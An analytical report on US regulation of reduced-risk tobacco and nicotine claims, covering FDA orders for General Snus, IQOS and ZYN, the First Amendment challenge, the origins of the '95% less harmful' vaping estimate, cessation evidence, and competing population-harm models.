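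In December 2016 the FDA refused the gum disease request and deferred the other two. It told the company that its evidence fell short but that it could amend the deferred requests. The FDA's *Lessons Learned from the First Review of Modified Risk Tobacco Product Applications* explains that removing a warning would imply that snus cannot cause the disease it names. Snus has lower levels of certain carcinogens than other American smokeless tobacco, but it still contains some. The few studies of mouth cancer had conflicting results, and the latest had found three times the risk among users.

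The broader claim about "health" failed because the evidence covered some harms, such as lung cancer, but not others, such as harm during pregnancy. The evidence also came mostly from Sweden and Norway, where people commonly use snus to quit smoking. The FDA's *Scientific Review of Modified Risk Tobacco Product Application* for General Snus found too little evidence that Americans would use snus to quit smoking rather than alongside cigarettes.

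The R Street Institute's *FDA rejects plea to correct smokeless tobacco warnings* objected that treating a missing warning as a claim forced the company to prove that snus had no risk at all, "a virtually impossible task". That describes the burden fairly, but the company's best evidence was about relative risk, while the warnings concern absolute risk. The FDA suggested that the company make a relative claim instead.

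Swedish Match submitted an amended application for General Snus in September 2018, and the FDA granted a modified risk order in October 2019. The approved claim is that using General Snus instead of cigarettes lowers the risk of six diseases: mouth cancer, heart disease, lung cancer, stroke, emphysema and chronic bronchitis. The claim specifies the comparator and the diseases, and the words "instead of" mean that smokers must switch completely. Snus can therefore accurately carry both a warning that it can cause mouth cancer and a claim that it is less likely to do so than cigarettes.

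The FDA renewed the order in November 2024 for eight years. Bernat (2024), in *Technical Project Lead Review of MRTPA(s)*, found that use was low among young people, that uptake was limited among adults, and that some people who had used both cigarettes and snus had stopped smoking. Buyers also understood that they had to give up cigarettes to benefit.

According to the American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network, members of the FDA's advisory committee noted that Swedish Match's follow-up surveyed only current snus users and did not test what people believed after seeing the claim. Such a survey cannot show how many smokers saw the claim and kept smoking. The benefit is probably real, but it can't be large because so few adults are taking up snus.

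### IQOS and VLN

IQOS, made by Philip Morris, heats a stick of tobacco without burning it. In 2016 the company applied to make two claims about disease or harm and one about exposure. In July 2020 the FDA refused the first two and allowed the third, that smokers who switch completely to IQOS significantly reduce their exposure to harmful or potentially harmful chemicals.

The exposure evidence was strong. *Technical Project Lead Review of MRTPA(s)* (Koblitz, 2026) reports that 107 of the 108 harmful or potentially harmful substances tested were undetectable or lower than in cigarette smoke. The reductions were mostly between 47% and 99.9% per stick, and between 20% and 99.8% per unit of nicotine. The range per unit of nicotine is a better guide to exposure if users continue until they have had their usual nicotine. Another 80 chemicals were higher than in cigarette smoke, but the FDA judged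 that these did not outweigh the reductions, partly because toxicology tests of the whole aerosol also pointed to lower toxicity.

The company had also measured exposure in people, which the old tar tests never did. The FDA's *Scientific Review of Modified Risk Tobacco Product Application* for IQOS cites substantial falls in biomarkers of exposure (traces in the body of what a person has taken in) to 15 harmful substances among smokers who switched completely.

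A claim that switching to IQOS reduces disease risk needed evidence about health outcomes, but Philip Morris had no long-term data. Two 90-day trials measured biomarkers of potential harm, which are early signs of damage. These barely differed between people who kept smoking, people who switched to IQOS and people who stopped smoking. Quitting reduces disease, so a trial too short to distinguish quitters from smokers reveals little about the effect of IQOS. A six-month trial found some differences, but the FDA could not tell whether they mattered clinically. Snus, by contrast, had long-term studies of disease in its users.

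Campaigners and the company each described the decision in terms that suited them. The FDA had found that IQOS was reasonably likely to lower the risk of disease and death, but that this had not yet been demonstrated. STOP, an anti-tobacco campaign group, wrote that the agency had agreed that IQOS "does not reduce risk" of disease and death. STOP also reports that Philip Morris promoted the order around the world as a "milestone for public health".

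For an exposure order, the Act requires tests showing that the claim will not mislead consumers into thinking the product "is or has been demonstrated to be less harmful". In Philip Morris's tests, people on average did rate IQOS as less risky than cigarettes, though the claim hardly affected their ratings. The FDA interpreted the Act as ruling out only inaccurate beliefs, including mistaken beliefs about how settled the evidence is. Because lower risk was reasonably likely, the agency accepted this belief.

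That interpretation is defensible, because people naturally infer less harm from less exposure, and a stricter interpretation might block nearly every exposure claim. But the looser interpretation also lets a company benefit from a belief about disease that it isn't allowed to advertise. The FDA considered a disclaimer stating that no one had shown a lower risk of disease, but expected it to do little good.

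The FDA renewed the exposure order in April 2026 with limited evidence about American users. A trade ruling had forced IQOS off the US market in November 2021, and it returned only in March 2025. Philip Morris never ran a planned two-year study of users. In one of the company's surveys, 48.8% of established IQOS users also smoked cigarettes. The FDA's advisers noted that using both probably does not reduce harm and may increase it.

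About half of current IQOS users in the survey called themselves former smokers. Koblitz compares this with the 7.5% of all smokers who had quit for at least six months in the past year. The comparison is weak because smokers who buy IQOS may be more eager to quit than other smokers, as those who chose light cigarettes may have been. The IQOS figure also leaves out people who had tried IQOS and gone back to smoking only cigarettes.

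The FDA's *Modified Risk Granted Orders* also lists two low-nicotine cigarettes, VLN King and VLN Menthol King, which received orders in December 2021. Describing a cigarette as low in nicotine is a claim about a substance, so the rule applies even if the advertisement never mentions health. The FDA later approved claims for Copenhagen snuff (2023) and ZYN pouches (2026), which brought the total to only five brands by mid-2026, 17 years after the Act.

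### The free-speech challenge

The e-cigarette maker Nicopure Labs and a trade group argued that section 911 violated the First Amendment by restricting true statements. The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit rejected the challenge in December 2019, in an opinion by Judge Pillard.

Pillard reasoned that regulators may use a seller's words to decide which rules apply to a product. The court had ruled in 2004 that a plant extract sold as a dietary supplement became subject to drug law once its maker claimed it treated a disease. In the same way, calling an e-cigarette safer than a cigarette makes it a modified-risk product, and selling it as one without an order is illegal.

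Pillard added that section 911 would be constitutional even if it did restrict speech. Under the Supreme Court's *Central Hudson* test, the government may restrict commercial speech that is neither misleading nor related to unlawful activity only if the restriction directly advances a substantial government interest and is no more extensive than necessary, which in practice means a reasonable fit between the restriction and that interest. Pillard found that preventing misleading claims about an addictive product met the test.

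The companies proposed disclaimers instead, but Congress had found that disclaimers did not work. The companies also proposed that the FDA act against false claims once products were on sale. Pillard objected that the government would then have to investigate an open-ended list of chemicals that the manufacturer knows more about, and that some customers would already be addicted by the time the government acted.

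The opinion's argument that the Act keeps out only misleading claims is weak, because the population standard could also block a claim that is true and that buyers understand. Pillard, quoting an earlier appeals court, answers that a claim may misrepresent its public health benefits if it "raises the aggregate number of people" using tobacco by making an unsafe product seem relatively safe. Yet someone who has never smoked could correctly understand that a product is safer than cigarettes but still harmful, and try it anyway. Blocking a claim to keep such people from starting is better defended as a way to prevent addiction than deception.

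The trial court found a "clear restriction on truthful and non-misleading speech" but still upheld the rules, according to *Nicopure Labs, LLC v. FDA* (2019) by the Washington Legal Foundation, which filed a brief against the FDA. When another group of challengers tried again in 2020, the appeals court considered the matter settled, according to Justia's *Moose Jooce v. Food & Drug Administration* (2020).

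### The cost of prior approval

The main criticism of section 911 is that it is slow and expensive and keeps true information from smokers. The order for General Snus came more than five years after the application and nearly nine years after the formal process began. The exposure order for IQOS took more than three and a half years, and the FDA renewed it 21 months after it had expired. Meanwhile, cigarettes already on sale in February 2007 could stay on the market without any review of their effect on public health. If Phillips is right that many smokers keep smoking because they don't know a low-risk alternative exists, the rule stops the companies with the strongest motive to tell them from doing so.

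Delaying a truthful claim can cause harm. Suppose a claim about a product with 5% of smoking's risk would persuade 100,000 smokers to switch. Each year of delay then causes as much harm as 95,000 people smoking for a year, minus any harm the product would have done to newcomers to tobacco. The harm from delay was probably much smaller for General Snus, since few adults took it up even after the claim appeared.

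Defenders of prior approval point to light cigarettes. It took decades to establish that they did not benefit smokers, so waiting a few years for evidence would have been a small sacrifice.

That history strongly supports requiring companies to measure what people actually inhale before advertising a reduction. It is a weaker reason to delay a claim already supported by long-term studies of disease, as the snus claim was. Nobody had such evidence for low-tar cigarettes when officials began recommending them.

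Other critics think the FDA is too lenient. Glantz (2019), in *FDA grants its first Modified Risk Order, for Swedish Snus*, saw the snus order as a sign that the agency was still willing to trust tobacco companies, which do much of the research it reviews. The Act offers some protection by requiring applicants to submit all their research on the product's health effects, including unfavourable results, and requiring the FDA to publish the application apart from trade secrets. If section 911 had existed in 1975, Philip Morris would have had to submit its own unfavourable test of how people smoked Marlboro Lights when applying to call them safer.

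## The FDA's 2026 decision on ZYN nicotine pouches

On June 30, 2026, the FDA let Swedish Match advertise ZYN as less risky than cigarettes. Swedish Match now belongs to Philip Morris International, which makes IQOS. ZYN, the most popular nicotine pouch brand in the United States, is a small white pouch that users tuck between lip and gum. It contains nicotine extracted from tobacco, along with flavouring, sweetener and filler, but no tobacco leaf.

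ZYN had been on the US market since 2014, and in January 2025 the FDA authorised the sale of the 20 products that the 2026 order covers (ten flavours in two strengths). The order therefore changed only what the company may say about them. The evidence that ZYN is safer than smoking was much better than the evidence that saying so would improve public health.

### "Instead of cigarettes"

The FDA order approves a single sentence, which begins "Using ZYN instead of cigarettes puts you at a lower risk of" and lists the same six diseases as the General Snus claim.

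As in the General Snus claim, "instead of cigarettes" means that the comparison is with smoking and that the user has to give up cigarettes. The company makes no claim about how ZYN compares with a nicotine patch or with using nothing. Someone who adds ZYN to a pack a day cannot expect the lower risk, and the comparison doesn't apply to people who have never smoked. The claim is accurate only for smokers who switch completely, so its effect depends on whether readers understand that.

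### Is ZYN less risky than smoking?

Chang reports that laboratories tested the pouches for 42 harmful or potentially harmful constituents and found 36 of them at levels too low to measure reliably. The other six were nicotine, nornicotine, acetaldehyde, formaldehyde, coumarin and naphthalene. Their levels were either no higher than in comparable smokeless tobacco or too low to be expected to pose a health risk. The laboratories could measure two carcinogenic nitrosamines in General Snus but not in ZYN.

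These tests are more informative than the old tar readings because nobody can absorb more of a substance from a pouch than it contains, whereas a smoker could draw far more from a cigarette than the testing machine did.

In early 2023, Swedish Match also measured toxic exposure in 198 healthy adults in Sweden, of whom 50 used only its pouches, 48 only snus, 50 only cigarettes and 50 no tobacco. After 14 days, the pouch users' biomarkers of toxic exposure were similar to those of non-users and consistently lower than those of smokers. Their nicotine levels were as high as smokers', and higher on some measures. The participants had chosen their own products, and the company did not adjust for other differences between the groups. Only about 65% of the pouch group used ZYN, and the group's pouches contained more nicotine on average than the American versions. These flaws probably matter little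 for the main result, since a study of another pouch brand, sponsored by British American Tobacco, also found much lower exposure in pouch users than in smokers.

Neither kind of evidence shows what happens to users' health over decades. No long-term studies of nicotine pouches exist, so Swedish Match borrowed the disease data from Swedish snus. People use both products in the same way, and ZYN contains less of nearly every harmful substance. In Swedish Match's *Background Material for ZYN Product MRTPAs* (2026), the company argues that the health effects of snus are therefore a likely upper limit for those of ZYN. Chang accepted the reasoning. The main figures, all for snus users who had never smoked, are:

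| Disease | Snus users' risk, relative to non-users (95% confidence interval) | Smokers' risk, relative to people who never smoked |
|---|---|---|
| Mouth cancer | 0.87 (0.57 to 1.32) | about 11 |
| Lung cancer | 0.8 (0.5 to 1.3) | about 25 (deaths) |
| Stroke | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.17) | about 2 (deaths) |
| Heart and circulatory disease | 1.27 (1.15 to 1.41, deaths) | 2.5 to 3 (deaths) |

For emphysema and chronic bronchitis, the argument is simply that snus and ZYN put nothing into the lungs.

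The gap between snus and smoking is narrowest for heart and circulatory disease. Snus users' excess risk of death from these diseases is 27%, roughly 14% to 18% of smokers' excess. That is well above Phillips's worst-case estimate that smokeless tobacco overall carries 5% of smoking's risk. The ratio is rough because the two figures come from different populations, and another analysis found no significant increase in heart attacks among snus users. It is still consistent with "lower risk", but it is a reason not to assume that ZYN is almost harmless to the heart.

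The stroke figure is less certain than it looks, because it comes from a single Swedish study. An FDA briefing paper for the agency's advisers also cites American studies, in which smokeless tobacco users who had never smoked had a 28% higher risk of stroke. Chang's final review omits that figure. American smokeless tobacco differs from snus, so the Swedish result may be the better guide to ZYN. Both estimates are well below the doubled risk among smokers.

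The snus data also explain why ZYN received a risk modification order when IQOS received only an exposure modification order. IQOS had no similar predecessor that people had used for decades.

The American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network and four other health groups objected to the use of evidence about snus to judge ZYN. They argue that the law requires evidence about each product, and that ZYN contains nicotine salts, which can make nicotine less harsh and more addictive. The FDA's reviewers expected ZYN to be no more addictive than General Snus. If ZYN exposes users to fewer toxins by the same route, snus is a sensible guide to its disease risk. The groups' objection is stronger for behaviour, because ZYN has ten flavours, heavy social media exposure and far more young users, which make snus a poor guide to how many people will take it up.

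### What people understood

To test the claim, Swedish Match showed each of 3,450 adults an online advertisement for ZYN once, either with or without the approved sentence. The company assigned each new participant to whichever group had fewer people at the time, within quotas for age, tobacco use and other characteristics, rather than at random.

The company did not ask whether these participants knew they had to stop smoking entirely. It relied instead on an older study of the General Snus claim, in which smokers were asked how many cigarettes a day they could smoke while using snus and still lower their risk of disease.

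| Answer | Saw the claim | Did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers: ZYN has a lower lung cancer risk than cigarettes | 48% | 44% |
| Smokers: ZYN has a lower mouth cancer risk than cigarettes | 39% | 35% |
| Smokers: ZYN has a lower lung cancer risk than nicotine replacement therapy | 27% | 23% |
| Young adults who never regularly used tobacco: ZYN has a lower mouth cancer risk than cigarettes | 32% | 21% |
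| Young adult smokers: zero cigarettes (snus study) | 56% | 45% |
| Older adult smokers: zero cigarettes (snus study) | 44% | 34% |

Swedish Match reported no significance tests for the ZYN comparisons. With about 500 smokers in each group, chance alone could easily produce a gap of four percentage points. A separate randomised trial, which Chang cites, tested the same sentence on unlabelled ZYN pouches and found a statistically significant but modest shift in belief. The claim therefore probably corrects some smokers' beliefs a little, but more than a third of the smokers who saw it thought ZYN's lung cancer risk was at least as high as that of cigarettes.

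The largest shift in the table for ZYN is among young adults who had never regularly used tobacco, and it is unlikely to be due to chance. These participants also rated ZYN's absolute risk of mouth cancer lower after seeing the claim. Their new belief is correct, but the claim is not meant for them. Their intentions to use ZYN were low whether or not they saw the claim.

Smokers who saw the claim were also no more likely to say they would use ZYN, and no less likely to say they would quit smoking.

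The result for nicotine replacement therapy is awkward because the claim never mentions it and nothing in the application shows that ZYN is safer than a patch or gum. Chang gives two reasons not to worry. Participants who rated each product separately still gave nicotine replacement the lower risk, and the claim did not weaken smokers' intentions to quit. The second reason is incomplete, because a smoker who chooses ZYN over a patch may intend to quit just as much as before but use nicotine for longer. The four-point gap could also be due to chance, so the study doesn't settle the question.

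Chang judged that smokers understood "instead of" adequately. In the snus study, the claim improved understanding by about ten percentage points in both age groups, but 44% of young smokers and 56% of older ones still gave an answer other than zero after reading it. The older group's result is more worrying because, as FDA adviser Neal Benowitz pointed out, smokers over 35, and especially over 50, face the greatest danger from smoking.

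Swedish Match points to a later study, the follow-up of current snus users, in which more than 80% correctly answered "zero cigarettes". That is weak evidence of how smokers would understand the claim when seeing it for the first time. Another adviser, Lucy Popova, doubted that any short phrase would be enough. In her research, even a detailed explanation of switching completely raised the share of correct answers only from about 12% to 20%.

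### Who uses ZYN, and who stops smoking

Swedish Match's evidence of complete switching comes from people who had not seen the claim. In a survey of 1,266 ZYN users, 42% recalled smoking in the weeks before they started ZYN, and 15% still smoked when surveyed, typically five or six months after starting. The company then followed 346 ZYN users for ten weeks. The share who also smoked fell from 15.9% to 8.1%, so about half of those using both products stopped smoking. Nearly a quarter of the 346 gave up all tobacco products except ZYN.

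Those figures are probably too optimistic. About half of the ZYN users left the ten-week study early, and the company reported switching only for those who finished. If people using both products left at the same rate as everyone else, and none of those who left stopped smoking, the share who stopped would be about a quarter instead of half. Ten weeks is also too short to show whether people stayed off cigarettes.

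In a 2022 national survey, about 25% of adults who used nicotine pouches still smoked, 34% had quit smoking and 41% had never smoked. Fewer than 2% of adults who had ever tried a pouch were new to tobacco, so most of the pouch users who had never smoked had probably used some other tobacco product.

These numbers allow a rough check on the product's effect. If pouches carry 5% of the risk of smoking, 100 pouch users together bear as much risk from pouches as five smokers do from cigarettes. The product then reduces total harm among adults if more than five of the 34 former smokers would otherwise still be smoking. If pouches carry 15% of the risk, close to the ratio for heart disease, the threshold rises to 15. The first threshold looks easy to meet, but the second is less certain because some of the 34 will have quit before they ever tried a pouch.

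The total risk also includes use by teenagers. In the 2025 National Youth Tobacco Survey, 1.7% of middle and high school students currently used nicotine pouches, and 69% of them usually used ZYN. Use among high school students rose from 1.4% in 2022 to 2.3% in 2025, though it was stable in the last year of that period. The health groups compare this to the early years of e-cigarettes, when youth use also grew slowly before it surged.

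Nicotine pouches also harm some people who never chose to use them. Calls to US poison centres about pouches of all brands rose from 181 in the second quarter of 2022 to 906 in the first quarter of 2025. About three-quarters of the cases with a known age involved children under five. The centres recorded three cases with major effects and no deaths, but had no outcome data for about half the cases. ZYN cans have child-resistant lids, which help only if users close them.

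Chang weighed the risks and benefits without quantifying them. The review describes dual use as common but often temporary and youth use as "relatively low", and concludes that the benefit to smokers who switch completely outweighs both. That conclusion is reasonable for the product itself, given the available figures.

### Would the claim itself do any good?

The FDA's advisory committee met on January 22, 2026. According to the minutes, FDA's *Meeting of the Tobacco Products Scientific Advisory Committee* (2026), members agreed that the evidence supported the claim, but generally thought there was too little evidence that the claim would lead smokers to try ZYN or switch to it. Some members feared that repeated exposure to the claim would encourage young people to start, and others did not.

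The FDA asked the committee to discuss these questions but not to vote on them. Glantz (2026) considers the lack of a vote unlawful in *FDA broke the law when it did not allow TPSAC to vote*. Two members said during the meeting that they would have voted no, according to the American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network. Chang treats the discussion as the committee's recommendation.

The five health groups based their main objection on the advisers' doubts. They read the Act as requiring the claim itself to produce a benefit, so in their view people who switched before the claim existed are not evidence that it does. Swedish Match's own study found that the claim did not change what smokers intended to do.

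Chang does not say whether that reading of the Act is right, but gives reasons to expect a benefit. In the study, 19% of the smokers already used nicotine pouches, so their intentions had little room to rise. People who see the claim many times may respond more than people who see it once. The review also argues that accurate information helps smokers make an informed choice, and that repeated advertising would remind people who use both products to switch completely.

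The first argument is weak, because the other 81% of smokers could still have changed their minds. The argument from repetition is more plausible, but as Chang acknowledges, it applies equally to teenagers and to smokers who might otherwise quit. Informed choice is a good reason to permit a true statement, but the population standard is about health.

A better defence is that a claim could do a lot of good through an effect too small for this study to detect. Nearly 30 million American adults smoke, so persuading one in a thousand to switch completely would mean about 30,000 people switching. If pouches carry 5% of smoking's risk, it would take 570,000 new users to cancel that benefit, which is more than the 480,000 students who used any nicotine pouch in 2024. If they carry 15%, it would take 170,000.

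The same study was also far too small to rule out an increase of that size among young people. It included nobody under 21, and Swedish Match used adults aged 21 to 24 as a stand-in. The company also cites a model it commissioned, which estimates that pouches could save 600,000 American lives by 2050 even on pessimistic assumptions. But that model concerns pouches replacing cigarettes and does not isolate the added effect of an advertising claim.

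The health groups are therefore right that nobody has shown a benefit from the claim itself. The FDA's decision makes sense if the Act lets the agency count the product's benefits as benefits of the claim, or if a reasonable prediction is enough. Under the stricter reading, the evidence supports the claim that ZYN is safer than smoking, but not the finding that making this claim will improve public health.

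### Five years, with monitoring

The FDA limited the order to five years, compared with the eight it gave General Snus on renewal. In its announcement, the FDA (2026) said it may withdraw the order if youth use rises significantly, but it gave no figure for a significant rise.

Within 30 days of the order, Swedish Match had to submit plans for postmarket surveillance. Its studies must follow, at several points in time:

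- whether ZYN users smoked before, still smoke, or have switched completely
- whether users have seen the claim and understand that they must stop smoking
- how risky users think ZYN is compared with quitting all tobacco or never using it
- how many people under 18, and how many aged 18 to 20, use ZYN

The company must also report sales by region and type of shop, serious health problems, and the results of any other consumer surveys, including those of its rewards programme members. It must send the FDA new advertisements 30 days before using them, but does not need the agency's approval to run them.

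The questions about risk relative to quitting and never using are useful because the original study did not test how the claim affected beliefs about those comparisons. But the order requires the company to test understanding only among ZYN users. Chang had also called for monitoring understanding among adults who smoke. Without that, the surveys could miss smokers who misunderstood the claim and never switched, a group the General Snus follow-up also missed.

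It will also be hard to separate the effect of the claim from the general growth in pouch sales. The most direct method would be to introduce the claim in some regions before others and compare them, but the order does not require this. If ZYN use rises everywhere after 2026, both supporters and critics of the claim will be able to cite the data as support.

The FDA also left much of the marketing to the company's discretion. In its order letter, the FDA says that ZYN's sponsorship of sports events and concerts and its rewards for frequent buyers are tactics known to appeal to young people. It recommends but does not require that the company avoid influencers and limit sponsorship to events aimed at adults. Swedish Match says it does not pay influencers and uses only models aged 35 or over.

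Early reactions resembled the earlier objections. Colliver (2026), in *FDA Clears Zyn*, reports that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco fear the claim will help recruit a new generation of users, and that other pouch makers could follow with similar claims. Swedish Match's first annual reports to the FDA are due around mid-2027.

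## E-cigarettes and the "95% less harmful" figure

An e-cigarette heats a liquid, usually containing nicotine and flavourings, into an aerosol that the user inhales. It burns no tobacco, so users take in much less of what makes smoking deadly. British health organisations agreed in the Royal College of Physicians' *Joint statement from public health bodies* that vaping is significantly less harmful than smoking. Few researchers dispute this, but they disagree about how much less harmful vaping is and about whether total harm has fallen in countries where many teenagers took it up.

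The best-known estimate, that vaping is about 95% less harmful than smoking, goes back to the judgment of 12 experts at a two-day workshop in London in July 2013.

### How the experts scored the products

The psychopharmacologist David Nutt led the exercise for a British group, the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs. *Estimating the Harms of Nicotine-Containing Products Using the MCDA Approach* (Nutt, Phillips and colleagues, 2014) describes how the experts compared 12 products, from cigarettes to nicotine patches, on 14 criteria. Seven covered harm to users, such as death, illness and dependence, and seven covered harm to others, including crime, economic cost and environmental damage.

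On each criterion, the most harmful product scored 100, and zero meant no harm. The experts then weighted each criterion by asking how big the gap was between the most and least harmful products, and how much that gap mattered. The weights add up to 100, with 67 for harm to users and 33 for harm to others:

overall score = sum of (weight × score) / 100

Cigarettes scored 99.6, snus 5, e-cigarettes 4, and nicotine replacement products such as patches about 2.

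These overall scores combine the harm per user with the number of users. Small cigars matched cigarettes on three of the most important harms to users, yet their overall score was only about two-thirds that of cigarettes. The difference comes from economic cost and injury to others, because the experts scored both according to worldwide use, and far fewer people smoke small cigars. The e-cigarette's score would likewise rise if more people vaped, even if the devices stayed the same.

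*E-cigarettes are less harmful than smoking* (Nutt, Phillips and colleagues, 2016) says that Public Health England, then the government's public health agency, avoided most of this problem by using only the harms to users. E-cigarettes scored almost nothing for harm to others, so nearly all of their 4 points must have been for harm to users. Four out of a possible 67 is about 6%, which fits "around 95% less harmful".

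Public Health England announced the figure in August 2015 as the "current best estimate" in *E-cigarettes around 95% less harmful than tobacco estimates landmark review*. In Tobacco Reporter's *Vaping 95 percent less harmful than smoking*, Ann McNeill, who co-led the review, used the figure to estimate that 80,000 deaths a year would fall to about 4,000 if every smoker in England switched. That calculation assumes that all smokers switch completely and nobody else starts vaping, so it describes the best possible outcome at that level of risk.

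### Objections to the evidence and the funding

*The Lancet*'s editorial *E-cigarettes* (2015) criticised the figure within days. According to a summary by Nutt's panel, the editorial objected that the panel had little evidence, relied on its members' opinions, and may have been biased by how it chose its members and by their conflicts of interest.

In its 2014 paper, the panel had already acknowledged a "lack of hard evidence for the harms of most products" on most criteria, and said there was no formal rule for choosing the experts. In its 2016 reply, the panel argued that the objection about evidence did not apply to e-cigarettes, because millions of people had bought them since 2006 with few signs of serious harm and biomarkers were broadly reassuring. The biomarkers are a good reason to expect lower risk. Seeing few signs of serious harm by 2016 is much weaker evidence, because smoking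 usually takes decades to cause lung cancer.

The panel also insisted that its members had supplied "expert judgements, not opinions". They gave reasons for their scores. For example, they scored e-cigarettes as worse than cigarettes for direct poisoning because people can get at the liquid nicotine. Such reasons can support a ranking, but they don't show whether the right number is 4 or 12.

Euroswiss Health paid for the work, and an Italian anti-smoking league supported it. One panel member had consulted for an e-cigarette distributor. The journal's editors added a note that another member, Karl Fagerström, had connections with a company associated with British American Tobacco. The panel replied that Euroswiss Health took no money from tobacco or e-cigarette companies, and that open debate at the workshop had made it impossible for one biased member to sway the result. Debate may have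 prevented that, but it does little to correct a view that most of the group already shares.

Some later critics argue that the figure is out of date even if it was once right. In a 2020 editorial, Thomas Eissenberg of Virginia Commonwealth University and five co-authors call it a "factoid", according to VCU's *An often-made claim that e-cigarettes are '95% safer' is not valid*. They point out that many newer devices have 10 to 20 times the power of most 2013 models and produce more aerosol. Newer liquids also contain nicotine salts, which let users inhale higher concentrations of nicotine.

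These are good reasons not to apply a 2013 score to a 2020 product. But more nicotine in the liquid doesn't necessarily mean more toxins, since a user who wants a certain dose can take fewer puffs. Eissenberg goes further and says that nobody knows whether vaping is any less lethal than smoking. That seems too strong, since vapers are exposed to much less of the main toxins than smokers are.

### What later British reviews kept

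Public Health England's next review, in 2018, found that vaping poses "only a small fraction of the risks of smoking", according to *Public Health England publishes independent expert e-cigarettes evidence review*. The agency was still using the 95% figure that December. A letter in The Guardian, *Figures on vaping safety need clarifying* (2019), objected to the wording "95% safer" because smoking is not safe by any standard. If smoking kills one in two lifelong smokers, as the British health bodies say, a product with 5% of that risk would still kill about 1 in 40 lifelong users.

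A 2022 review by the agency's successor again found that vaping poses a small fraction of smoking's risk, but only over the short and medium term. *A thematic analysis of tobacco industry responses to the Scottish Government's consultation* notes the review's warnings that vaping is not risk-free and that its long-term effects remain unknown. The later reviews kept the conclusion that vaping is much less harmful than smoking, which the evidence supports much better than it supports an exact percentage.

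### Do e-cigarettes help smokers quit?

Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, updated its review of e-cigarettes in August 2026. Cochrane's *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking* covers 80 studies with 29,861 smokers. The main result comes from 11 trials that compared nicotine e-cigarettes with nicotine replacement therapy in 4,114 people. Those given e-cigarettes were 1.61 times as likely to stop smoking for at least six months (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 2.12), according to CED Clinic's *What the Latest Evidence Shows About Nicotine E-Cigarettes for Smoking Cessation*. Cochrane rates this finding high certainty, its top grade.

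Of every 100 people, 8 to 10 quit with e-cigarettes, compared with 6 with nicotine replacement. Clearing the Air's *Vapes make smokers 61 per cent more likely to quit than patches* (2026) gives the plausible range as one to seven extra quitters per 100. About 5 in 100 quit with no help or with counselling alone, but the comparison between this group and e-cigarette users is less certain because participants knew which treatment they were getting.

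The trials do not show that e-cigarettes work better than nicotine replacement at its best, which means a patch, a faster-acting product and counselling together, as the pharmacist Darush Attar-Zadeh points out in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Vapes more effective than other smoking cessation methods, Cochrane review finds* (2026).

E-cigarettes also keep many people on nicotine. CEBM's *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* (2025) reports that 54% of those who used them to quit were still vaping at six months. If 54 out of 100 people vaped for life and each took on the full extra risk of vaping, while nobody stayed on nicotine replacement, the benefit of four extra quitters would disappear once vaping carried more than about 7% of smoking's risk. These assumptions are deliberately harsh, since many of the 54 will stop vaping and some would otherwise have smoked more. But the calculation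 shows that the size of the relative risk matters even when e-cigarettes help more people quit. Murray, Evison and Callister (2022), in *Nicotine or tobacco abstinence?*, also calculate the net harm for different values of that risk.

### Teenagers and Juul

American teenagers took up e-cigarettes quickly, then largely gave them up. These figures from the National Youth Tobacco Survey, a federal survey of students, show the share of high school students who had used each product in the past 30 days:

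| Year | E-cigarettes | Cigarettes |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1.5% | 15.8% |
| 2016 | 11.3% | 8.0% |
| 2019 | 27.5% | 5.8% |
| 2024 | 7.8% | 1.7% |

At the 2019 peak, the best-selling brand was Juul, a slim device with pods of nicotine-salt liquid. On September 9, 2019, the FDA sent Juul Labs a warning letter for making reduced-risk claims without the order that US law requires. The letter cited congressional testimony from that July about a Juul representative who spoke at a school. According to the testimony, the representative told students that the product was "totally safe" and that the FDA was about to declare it 99% safer than cigarettes, and advised one student to recommend Juul to a friend addicted to nicotine. The FDA also objected to a letter from Juul's chief executive suggesting that smokers could get the satisfaction they wanted without the harm of combustion.

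"Totally safe" is a false statement about absolute risk. The 99% figure was attributed to the FDA, which had made no such finding. Even an accurate comparison with cigarettes would have misled most of the students, because few of them smoked. But a handful of school talks cannot explain a national trend, and nobody has measured how much Juul's safety claims contributed to that trend compared with its flavours, nicotine or popularity on social media.

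In July 2025 the FDA authorised the sale of Juul's tobacco- and menthol-flavoured products, but by mid-2026 no e-cigarette had an order allowing a reduced-risk claim.

### Two models with opposite results

Two American research groups tried to add up the benefits and harms. David Levy and colleagues, whose model appeared online in October 2017 and in print in 2018, estimated an enormous gain. Soneji, Sung and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying population-level health benefits and harms of e-cigarette use*, estimated a loss. The main assumptions were:

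| | Levy, optimistic | Levy, pessimistic | Soneji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model covers | Vaping replaces most smoking within ten years | The same | Effects of one year's vaping, in 2014 |
| Smokers | 5% of people still smoke after ten years | 10% still smoke | Smokers who vape have 0.86 times the odds of quitting |
| Young people | Take up vaping at the rate they would have taken up smoking | 1.5 times that rate | Those who try vaping have 3.5 times the odds of starting to smoke |
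| Vaping's risk as a share of smoking's | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| Life-years | 86.7 million gained | 20.8 million gained | 1.5 million lost |

Levy's group assumed the fall in smoking rather than predicting it. In *Assuming ecigs will cut smoking does not prove that ecigs will save*, Glantz (2017) calls the result a tautology and lists other favourable assumptions, including that nobody both smokes and vapes and that no young vaper moves on to cigarettes. Glantz then ran the model with the same fall in smoking but no e-cigarettes. The gain rose from 86.7 million to 91.4 million life-years, because the people who stopped smoking no longer faced the risk of vaping.

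Glantz is right that the model cannot show whether e-cigarettes reduce smoking, and Levy's group described it as a hypothetical strategy, not a forecast. But the model does show that replacing most smoking with vaping would bring a large benefit even if vaping carried far more than 5% of smoking's risk. In the pessimistic scenario, the gain disappears only when vaping carries about 55% of smoking's risk for women and 71% for men.

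In 2014, 3.49 million American smokers who had recently tried to quit were using e-cigarettes. Soneji's group used a model to estimate that this produced only 2,070 extra long-term quitters, with a range from 42,900 fewer to 46,200 more. Meanwhile, 3.64 million people aged 12 to 29 who had never smoked had tried an e-cigarette. The group estimated that 168,000 of them would be smoking daily in their late thirties as a result. Each would lose about nine years of life, which accounts for nearly all of the estimated loss.

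The 95% figure has little effect on this model's result. Raising vaping's relative risk from 5% to about 50% increases the loss only from 1.51 million to 1.60 million life-years, because the harm comes from cigarettes smoked by people who started with vapes, and the relative risk applies only to the few smokers who quit.

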